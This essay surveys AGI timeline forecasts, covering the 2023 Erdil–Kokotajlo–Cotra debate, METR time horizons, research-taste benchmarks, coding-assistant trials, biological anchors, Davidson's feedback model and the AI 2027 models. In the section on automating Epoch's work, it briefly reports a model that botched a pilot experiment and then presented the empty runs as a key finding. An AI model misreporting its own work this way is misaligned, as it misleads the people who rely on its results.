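The olympiad gold came in less than half the time he had allowed. The revenue entry is a reader's projection, posted below the debate. AI companies' revenue had been tripling every year, and at that rate OpenAI's would grow from about $4 billion in 2024 to more than $30 billion in 2026. Erdil found this point especially persuasive. He also thought AI would reach its 2030s abilities with at least a hundred times more training compute than most of the 2026 Claude models used.

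He predicted more accurately which kinds of weakness would remain. In 2023 he expected the term AGI to become less and less meaningful, because AI would meet some definitions long before others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", but the model still can't take over most remote jobs.

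In early 2025 Erdil shortened his median timeline from 40 years to 30. He stopped short of halving it because AI was improving only about as fast as he had expected at staying coherent over long tasks and carrying out plans. Since then, the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has risen from about an hour to a working week, which suggests that he was too slow to update on those abilities.

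Kokotajlo's four years end in November 2027, so it is too early to judge his median. As of December 2026, AI cannot do 99% of remote jobs. Around the time of the debate, he also made a year-by-year forecast, which appears in a discussion with him. He put 15% on AGI arriving in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and 10% on 2027. AGI has not arrived in the first three years, which is not very surprising given that he put the chance at 45%.

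It should still have moved his forecast. If he had learned nothing since except that AGI hadn't arrived, rescaling his remaining 55% would put the chance of AGI in 2027 at only 18% and his median in early 2033. His actual forecasts are several years earlier, so he must regard the progress of the past three years as strong enough evidence for short timelines to outweigh the years without AGI.

One of Kokotajlo's predictions is easier to judge. He is a philosopher who doesn't write code, but he had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He proposed a bet to Erdil on when AI assistants would be able to build and run most of these experiments, while he designed them and interpreted the results. He thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. AI agents now routinely do this kind of work, as the TasteVal study described below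 shows, so Kokotajlo appears to be right.

If AI still can't do nearly all remote work at the end of 2027, Erdil's 6% will have been the best of the three probabilities for AGI by that date. His scenario for the years in between was much too slow, but he could still have been right about how much remained to be done.

### The abilities that were missing

The sceptics of 2023 named at least four abilities that language models lacked. The models couldn't form long-term memories or learn on the job. They produced an answer in one pass, without exploring and revising as people do. They also had poor judgement about which research was worth doing.

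One reader of the debate proposed testing memory and exploration together with a software project that takes a skilled person a week. The reader thought nobody could complete such a project without keeping track of earlier decisions and revising them, and that notes and repeated prompting were weak substitutes for this. The reader also thought AI was unlikely to manage such projects by 2027. In November 2026, the best models had a 50% success rate on METR tasks that take people about a week.

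They did so without clearly acquiring the missing memory. GPT-5 still scored zero in 2025 for storing new long-term memories. So either the substitutes were better than the reader expected or the projects needed less memory than they seemed to. METR's tasks probably make it easier to manage without long-term memory, because even the people timed on them start without knowing the project. In most jobs, someone with three years in the role is far more useful than a newcomer, and a test on which everyone is a newcomer can't measure that advantage.

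Learning on the job has changed least. In the 2023 debate, another participant asked Erdil about a hypothetical AI, trained on platform and adventure games, that became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. Erdil said seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards the shorter timelines. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) still lists quick mastery of unfamiliar video games as one of the main differences between people and current AI.

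Exploratory work has changed most, at least in mathematics. Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. AI has also produced hundreds of other important results, some of which leading mathematicians had sought for decades. Many came from persistence and from connecting ideas in distant fields. Only two years earlier, Patel had complained that language models couldn't make such connections. Erdil's worry in 2023 that AI would lose coherence over long chains of thought no longer holds for mathematics.

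A proof can be checked, however, and an AI can practise on problems whose answers are known. The same article quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. AI has been better at settling conjectures, particularly by finding counterexamples, than at inventing theories. Dreyfus might have said that this progress, though impressive, need not lead to human-level ability.

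#### Research judgement

Several recent studies have tested research judgement directly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and measures the last two. Each of its eight tasks gives the AI a fixed, open-ended problem in AI research. The AI decides which experiments to run, a separate coding agent builds and runs them, and the AI draws conclusions and tries again until it has used 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. Since every model works with the same coding agent, differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison.

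The score is a compute multiplier. An AI that needs half as much experimental compute as an expert to reach the same result has a multiplier of 2. The study included 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the AI with the best expert attempt on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. Because there were so few tasks, the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1.

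The speed of improvement depends on what one measures. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and about every three months after that. Their final scores didn't accelerate in this way and double every 14.6 months. Both can be true if experts make slow progress late in a task, because matching a slightly higher score would then take them much more compute. A forecaster who extends the three-month figure is partly relying on this conversion of scores into expert compute.

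TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, and AI does worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. AI had written all the proposals, and the benchmark kept only pairs on which researchers held strong views, so these should have been among the easier judgements.

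*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025, had them write over 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with research published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. The comparison is biased against the models, because a good idea that no human published would count as a miss.

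These studies cover different fields and use different methods, which makes their agreement more convincing. By late 2026 AI could match or beat experts at investigating a given question, but was clearly worse than experts at choosing one. Kokotajlo argued in 2023 that such a weakness needn't hold AI research back much, because AI could greatly speed it up by doing the engineering while people chose the direction. But a job isn't fully automated if a person must first choose the question.

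### Tests compared with work

Randomised trials of coding assistants assign access to AI by chance, so they can separate its effect from the enthusiasm of its users. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to write a small web server, and those with GitHub's Copilot took 56% less time. Three larger trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company, and those with an assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

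METR ran a trial in early 2025 with harder and more realistic work. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for years, and they were allowed to use AI on about half of the tasks, chosen at random. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time. It made them 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

At that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tests, so a model could score well on self-contained tasks and still slow down experts who knew their projects well. The trial also showed that people's impressions of AI's usefulness are unreliable. Those impressions include the reports from friends that Cotra relied on in early 2025 when she estimated the typical gain at 5% to 30%.

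METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now seemed to work about 18% faster with AI, though within the margin of error the result was also consistent with no effect. Many programmers had declined to do some of their tasks without AI, which probably removed from the trial the tasks where it helped most. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to have it randomly withheld, so trials of this kind will become harder to run.

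AI companies have since published figures that suggest much larger effects. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during one summer. Neither figure comes from an experiment, and spending measures how much researchers use AI rather than how much they gain from it. Still, the figures suggest that by late 2026 AI companies had reached something like the co-worker stage of Kokotajlo's scenario, about a year later than the scenario projected.

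Helping with code is still far from replacing a worker. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested replacement more directly in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

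The models failed mostly through poor judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's charts but produced a cluttered one. AI did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. In Hong's later test, no model met the standard for staff, including the stronger models of November.

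An AI that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria it misses may be the hardest. But it could also be closer than it seems. Suppose a task has ten criteria, all of which must be met, and an AI meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per criterion, it completes about 1% of tasks. At 95% it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. A long period in which AI completes almost no tasks could therefore end suddenly.

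That has already happened to one of Epoch AI's tasks. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the organisation has partly automated that step and removed it from the test. Removing it is sensible for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it means average scores will understate how much of the work AI has taken over.

Cotra had expected a product that could reliably book flights and do simple shopping to arrive before AI could do coding tasks of an hour or more, but the coding came first. She took the lack of such products in 2024 as some evidence for longer timelines. Kokotajlo gave this almost no weight, because he expected useful assistants to become widespread only a year or two before superintelligence. If he is right, slow adoption in ordinary jobs is weak evidence that AGI is more than a few years away.

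### Two sceptics in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel had argued since 2025 that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. Even a brilliant employee would need constant supervision if they forgot every correction by the next morning. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. In early 2026, he still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

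Patel changed his mind between August and November 2026. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI is good at, because researchers can measure whether a new method works and don't need a theory of why. He gives the example of the transformer, which a researcher friend thinks people could have invented two years earlier by combining known ideas.

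Patel hasn't withdrawn his earlier objection. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", and he considers current AI worse than people at almost everything. His new argument is that AI doesn't need to learn like a person to do AI research, and that automated research could then make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He expects researchers to find the missing learning abilities in the course of that progress.

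This makes the first part of the forecast much easier to defend against Dreyfus, because AI research is close to what time horizons and TasteVal measure. No trend supports the second part, the step from automated research to human-level ability in everything. Patel defends it mainly on the grounds that improvements in AI have tended to be general. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, and companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, yet both proved useful for many other things.

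One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, including a model's error in predicting new text and the time it takes to master a new game. Some evidence supports Wu's objection. Designing AI evaluations is this kind of work, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. If people must keep designing the measures, AI research will speed up less than Patel expects.

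Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has moved in the same direction but not as far. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median for full automation is 2040, about 13 years away. Cotra's median was equally far off in 2023. Erdil's expected wait has shrunk by about 27 years in three years. The questions aren't identical, and full automation is probably the harder target, so the actual change may be even larger.

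Erdil and Kokotajlo now disagree mainly about the software-only singularity, in which AI keeps speeding up AI research without extra compute. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of training data to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to justify that much confidence.

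Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any computer game sold on Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. In 2023, the demonstration that would have changed his view most was AI quickly learning an unfamiliar game, and that ability has changed least since then. Beating the Steam games would resolve his old doubt only if AI learned each new one in about an hour, as people do, rather than after long practice.

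## Structured timeline models and how they have fared

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil disagreed mainly about how much more progress AI needed to reach human level, and each estimated this largely by intuition. A structured model replaces part of that intuition with a calculation of when available compute will reach the estimated amount needed.

People made such calculations long before language models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists several early forecasts that compared computers with the speed of the human brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Both predictions still look reasonable 25 years later, which is unusual for forecasts of AI. But Moravec used the same kind of comparison both times and got dates 30 years apart, so the method's accuracy depends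 on the numbers that go into it.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 model first estimates how much training compute would be enough for transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody could measure this, so Cotra used several biological quantities as guesses, or "anchors". The smallest was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood. The largest was the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra counted only nematode worms for this anchor, because the other animals hardly affected the total.

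The anchors in between assume an artificial network about as powerful as a human brain. For these, the requirement depends on how long the AI must act before it can learn whether it did well:

training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples

If each example lasts an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much compute, or 3.6 more orders of magnitude. If it lasts a year, training takes 7.5 more orders of magnitude than with one-second examples. Cotra considered lengths from seconds to years, gave each anchor a weight, and combined them into a probability distribution. Its median was about 10³⁵ FLOP.

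The second step is to project effective compute, which grows as companies spend more on training, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. With a constant growth rate, the third step is simple:

years needed = log₁₀(requirement / current compute) / log₁₀(yearly growth)

Training GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP, so the gap in 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude annually and closes the gap in 21.6 years, around 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude annually and closes the gap in 11.7 years, around 2032.

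Cotra's own median was in the early 2050s, partly because the model doesn't assume constant growth. Spending can rise quickly only until training runs take up a noticeable share of the economy.

### Why GPT-4's exam results had nowhere to go

Scher's complaint about structured models applies well to this one, because GPT-4's exam scores are not evidence about the brain's computation, chip prices or companies' budgets.

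Forecasters can use results from current systems to update the model, but it gives them a rule only for lengthening the timeline. When a training run exceeds the compute that an anchor treated as sufficient and transformative AI doesn't appear, the forecaster can rule that amount out, which makes the timeline longer. If a system is much better than expected for its size, the forecaster can shift weight towards the smaller anchors, but has to judge how far by intuition.

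In 2023, Barnett proposed a method that starts from the measured performance of language models. Scaling laws divide a model's error in predicting text into two parts. One part will never go away, because human writing isn't fully predictable, and the other shrinks as training compute grows. The second part also determines how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. If it is *g* per token (a token is a word or piece of a word, and *g* is in natural-logarithm units), the judge needs on average about

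ln(10) / *g* = 2.3 / *g* tokens

to reach odds of 10 to 1. When *g* is 0.2, that is 12 tokens. When *g* is 0.001, it is 2,300 tokens, the length of a substantial article. Barnett's idea was to find the compute at which a model's text would pass for human over the length of, say, a scientific paper. An AI that could reliably write such papers could presumably do much of the thinking behind them. It might also manage the thinking without imitating people so well, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit.

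This bases the forecast partly on measurements of current models, but it also adds a guess about how perceptive human judges are. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces *g* by only about 30%, so getting from 0.2 to 0.001 would take 15 orders of magnitude more compute. But human judges are less perceptive than an ideal one, and if they need 50 times as much text, four orders of magnitude are enough. The date therefore depends heavily on the guess about human judges, which scaling laws don't supply.

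### Davidson's feedback loops

Biological anchors leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. Tom Davidson added this in a 2023 model, which Astral Codex Ten explained. He kept Cotra's estimate of the compute required and asked how much less would produce an AI able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value. He estimated one to nine orders of magnitude less, with most of the probability around four. In his model, as AI crosses this range, it attracts investment and does more of the research, so growth accelerates. Davidson expected the step from 20% to 100% to take about three years.

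A rough calculation shows why software progress could be so fast once AGI exists. Suppose 20,000 researchers currently need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. Suppose also that good ideas become scarcer, so that by the time of AGI a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. The computers that trained the AGI could then run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity. If each copy does as much as one researcher, the doubling would take about two weeks.

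That assumes the copies never have to wait for anything else, such as an experiment or a new chip. Davidson represented such bottlenecks with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on labour and compute, which I use here only for illustration, it is:

output = (½ × labour^*ρ* + ½ × compute^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The number *ρ* sets how well one input can replace the other. Davidson chose −0.5, based on similar cases in economics. With that value, multiplying labour by 100 without adding compute raises output only 3.3-fold, and no amount of labour can raise it more than fourfold. As *ρ* approaches zero, the formula approaches the kind Tadepalli used, in which the same increase in labour raises output tenfold.

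The median date for full automation in Davidson's model was in the early 2040s. Alexander was suspicious of how closely this matched informed opinion at the time. Someone who builds a model with dozens of uncertain inputs will tend to recheck them when the result looks absurd but not when it looks sensible, so the output can drift towards what people already believe without any dishonesty. Davidson's median was also later than Cotra's updated one, although he had added a factor that could only make the date earlier.

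### The report card

By 2025, forecasters could compare the inputs of both models with five years of data. John Crox did this for Davidson's model, and in February 2026 Alexander, who had also worked on *AI 2027*, used the results to explain what went wrong with biological anchors. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. On Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold, because compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. (The two 3.6s are a coincidence, since the first includes algorithmic progress and the second doesn't.)

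The forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which was forecast at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. Correcting one input at a time in the twelve-orders calculation shows how much this error mattered.

| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Compute only | 4.7× | 17.9 |
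| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Both | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Cotra based the estimate mainly on the image-recognition measurement mentioned earlier, which gave about 1.7-fold a year, and then lowered it to 1.3. Even without that adjustment, the estimate would have been far too low. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is slow on easy ones like that image-recognition test, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.

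Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least thought. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted this at the time and argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra had entered algorithmic progress as a single value instead of a range, which made the final distribution too narrow. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI as early as the median forecast of 2026.

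With corrected inputs, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030, which Alexander counts in its favour. In Crox's recalculation, faster growth alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox combined this with Davidson's estimate of how much more compute full automation needs, and lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The two changes together gave 2028, and averaging over faster and slower scenarios gave 2030.

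Crox's second change partly answers Scher, because it derives the requirement from the performance of current systems. It also makes the corrected date depend on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admitted was hard to support with data.

In his central scenario, AI could automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20% by the end of 2026. Anthropic put the share of its research and development led by Claude at under 1% in February 2026 and over 26% in August. The comparison is loose, because AI may be able to do tasks it isn't yet used for, but the scenario looks too fast for 2025 and about right for 2026. His aggressive scenario, with full automation by the end of 2026, has almost certainly failed.

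### Yudkowsky's objection to the whole method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, thought that correcting the inputs couldn't fix the biological anchors model. He didn't think the anchors were informative about what AI would need, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, and extrapolating from steady improvement in older machines wouldn't have predicted that people could by 1920. He also argued that Cotra's date was too late even if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, because researchers would have decades to find better ones first.

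Alexander replies that no such shift has happened. Existing methods kept improving at a measurable rate, and the largest break came in 2024, when companies trained models to reason at length before answering. He thinks this was too small to be what Yudkowsky had in mind. One critic of Alexander's defence disagrees. The critic notes that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before, and argues that reasoning was the kind of change that a forecasting model based on training compute would not account for.

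Whether reasoning was a new approach is partly a matter of definition. A defender of biological anchors can count it as algorithmic progress and keep the model with a higher growth rate. But if every surprise can go into that category, no discovery could show that progress isn't smooth. Kaplan's figures make this a practical problem. If compute had grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, a leading model at the end of 2026 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP, over ten times as much as most of that year's Claude models did. So more of the forecast now depends on algorithmic progress, the input that Cotra estimated least accurately.

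The same critic also questioned whether averaging guesses can produce knowledge. Multiplying rough estimates often works well, because some are too high and others too low. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. This fails if one of the factors is irrelevant to the answer, and the critic thought the computation done by worms was an obvious example. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. But the forecast then depends on one comparison with the brain, with little support from the other anchors.

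Yudkowsky's prediction of a date before the 2050s looks better than Cotra's original one, but it was also easier to get right because he committed to much less. Because Cotra gave numbers for every step, Crox and others could find the mistake and measure its effect. Nobody has been able to test the requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP. Alexander judges the corrected model by how well it agrees with present-day forecasts, which could also be wrong. At 10.7-fold annual growth, AI would have covered just under seven of the twelve orders of magnitude by December 2026. If human-level AI arrives well before 2032, that requirement was too high.

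### Forecasting without a requirement

Someone who trusts none of these estimates can fall back on the outside view. Davidson's earlier model, semi-informative priors, considers only how long people have tried to build AGI without success. Unlike Laplace's rule, it lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If the chance in the first year was 1/*a*, then after *n* failed years the chance of success within the next *k* years is:

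*k* / (*a* + *n* + *k* − 1)

If *a* is 300, then after 65 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI in the following 30 years is 30/394, or 7.6%. Davidson also considered versions that count growth in research effort or compute, instead of calendar years, as attempts. These give higher chances because both inputs have grown quickly.

In the calendar version, 2023 counts only as another year without AGI, so the forecast falls slightly even though GPT-4 was released that year. This makes the model even less responsive to current systems than biological anchors. The model is useful as a starting point for someone who hasn't yet looked at the details, but it gives no reason to ignore them afterwards.

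### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 models

When the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* in April 2025, it also published models forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The term meant an AI that could do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler model extended METR's trend in time horizons and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

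A physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the models and their code, and concluded that they were bad. A main criticism concerned the accelerating curve. If the horizon's first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting value. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The forecast uses data from current systems, but how capable those systems are barely affects the result, so they provide little evidence for it.

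titotal also showed that very different curves fitted the existing measurements about equally well. Later results haven't settled the matter. The table starts each curve at an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025 and compares it with two of METR's later measurements, which used a slightly different set of tasks.

| Curve | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 40 minutes | 49 minutes |
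| Doubles every 4 months | 1.4 hours | 2 hours |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 1.3 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Measured (Claude Opus 4.6, then Mythos Preview) | 1.2 hours | 3.1 hours |

The slow exponential did worst, but the other two are almost indistinguishable. By January 2029, one gives a horizon of less than four working months and the other gives an infinite horizon.

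In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticisms and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. One mistake was a bug in how the code estimated AI's effect on research speed, and fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Combined with a few smaller improvements and fixes for problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, the corrections moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

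The group kept the accelerating curve and said it should have given it more weight. It argues that AI better than people must eventually have an infinite horizon. It also argues that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks requires few new skills, because an AI that can already plan and correct its mistakes over centuries has most of what it needs. Both arguments support acceleration at some point, but neither shows that it had begun in 2025.

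They also disagreed about what such models are for. titotal thought people shouldn't base important decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support, and advised making plans that would still work if they were badly wrong about AI. The group answered that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that nobody can avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is relying on an AI timeline even if they refuse to state one, since the degree takes decades to pay off. That is a good reason to make a forecast, but not to trust a particular model. The original date was corrected by more than two years within months of publication, which suggests that readers should have treated it as very rough.

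### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced these models in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the new one, which has three stages:

| Stage | What AI learns to do | Milestone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the coding at an AI company | Automated Coder |
| 2 | Choosing research directions and learning from experiments as well as the best human researcher | Superhuman AI Researcher |
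| 3 | Improving itself without human researchers | Superintelligence, far better than the best people at nearly everything |

In the first stage, the forecaster decides what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will reach it. The model relates the horizon to effective compute rather than directly to time because the trend's pace could change. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that investment and hiring can't keep growing at their present rates into the 2030s, which would slow the trend, while AI that helps with research could speed it up.

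Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute and each later doubling takes 10% less. The horizon then becomes infinite after effective compute grows by three orders of magnitude. That takes 2.9 years if effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, but 5.8 years if its logarithm grows half as fast, a difference that extrapolating the horizon by calendar date would miss.

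The second and third stages depend on research judgement, which the group calls "taste". Better taste makes AI research more productive, but further discoveries become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, the second effect is stronger, and if only taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead. The model also includes growth in compute, so AI can still reach superintelligence without this feedback loop.

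With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder at the end of 2031, five years later than the old model did with an accelerating curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo's group attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI-assisted research. It attributes about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and changes to the time-horizon inputs. Most of the shift therefore came from rebuilding the model, and only a little from new evidence about AI. Faster progress in 2026 then brought the group's forecasts forward again.

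### How the modellers compare their own method with others

The group considered several other ways of forecasting AGI before choosing to extend a benchmark trend. It gives little weight to surveys, because experts disagree widely and their answers depend on the wording of the question. It thinks every forecaster needs intuition, but guesses that extending measured trends has the better record.

A third method is to extrapolate revenue. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but acknowledges that every earlier technology boom levelled off. It considers brain-based estimates surprisingly successful, but thinks time horizons are now better evidence of how much effective compute AGI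 needs.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjusted the model's output to later dates. Lifland moved the median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030. Kokotajlo also tried replacing the accelerating curve with an ordinary exponential, which delayed the model's date by five years.

Kokotajlo intuitively expected an earlier date than the model gave. He felt that "we just aren't more than 5 years away" from an Automated Coder, given how much had happened in the previous five, which is essentially Scher's argument. He decided that the model was probably right, but he still gave his intuition some weight. Less than a year later, his group's forecasts were earlier than the model's original output, so his intuition would have been a better guide to the group's later forecasts. Neither can be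 checked against the actual arrival date yet, because no Automated Coder has arrived.

### Putting a simple extrapolation beside the full model

By mid-2026 the group was less satisfied with time horizons, since it was unclear which horizon, if any, corresponded to an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project therefore added a much simpler forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work *u* times as fast with AI as without it, the forecast assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially:

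time to target = doubling time × log₂((target *u* − 1) / (current *u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target speed-up of 20. Reaching the target requires log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date around May 2028. The next table changes one estimate at a time, with the same starting month.

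| Change | Time to an Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Target speed-up of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Current speed-up of only 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Current speed-up of only 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The target matters less than it does with time horizons, but the current speed-up is hard to establish. METR's trial suggested a figure of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because of who took part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, but the two surveys weren't fully comparable because the earlier figure was a median for heavy users. Self-reports can also be wrong, as programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

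The full model can now use this speed-up, time horizons or company revenue to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The agreement between these three methods made the group more confident in August, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three use the same compute projections and the same people chose the inputs. The group admits it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its views. It tried not to look at the results while choosing the values, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple version. The dates assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a forecaster who expects regulation or a voluntary pause has to add the delay separately.

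### A difference of degree

Every model here that estimates a requirement also extends a trend, even though structured models are often presented as an alternative to extrapolation. The models differ in which trend they extend and in where they need a judgement about the endpoint.

| Method | Trend it extends | Judgement about the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| METR's extrapolation | Time horizons | A working month |
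| Simple coding forecast | How much AI speeds up programmers | A 20-fold speed-up |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 version | Effective compute, and time horizons as it grows | The horizon an Automated Coder needs |
| Davidson's 2023 model | Spending, chip prices and algorithms, with help from AI | Compute for full automation |
| Biological anchors | Spending, chip prices and algorithms | Compute suggested by brains and evolution |

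The methods lower in the table extrapolate from inputs that are further from what AI can do, so they rely more on judgement to connect those inputs with human-level ability. But they can account for changes that can't be seen in advance from a trend in ability, such as a chip shortage after 2030. Scher's complaint applies most strongly to biological anchors and much less to the AI Futures Model, whose forecast can change within weeks of a new METR measurement.

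A drawback of that responsiveness is that the AI Futures Model partly uses the same data as METR's own extrapolation, so similar dates from the two are not fully independent evidence. If METR's tasks make AI look more useful than it is in ordinary work, both dates will be too early. The biological anchors model would not share that error, because it uses no measurements of what AI can do.

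## How much weight to give extrapolation

A forecaster who has both a trend and a structured model must decide how much weight to give each. Scher said extrapolation should get between 20% and 95%.

Scher's complaint that structured models have no place for evidence from current systems supports only the lower limit. Scher calls this omission a kind of "measurability bias", and wrote the post partly as permission to learn from new systems without a model to put them in. The post doesn't argue for stopping at 95%, although the risk that a trend will break is an obvious reason to stop there.

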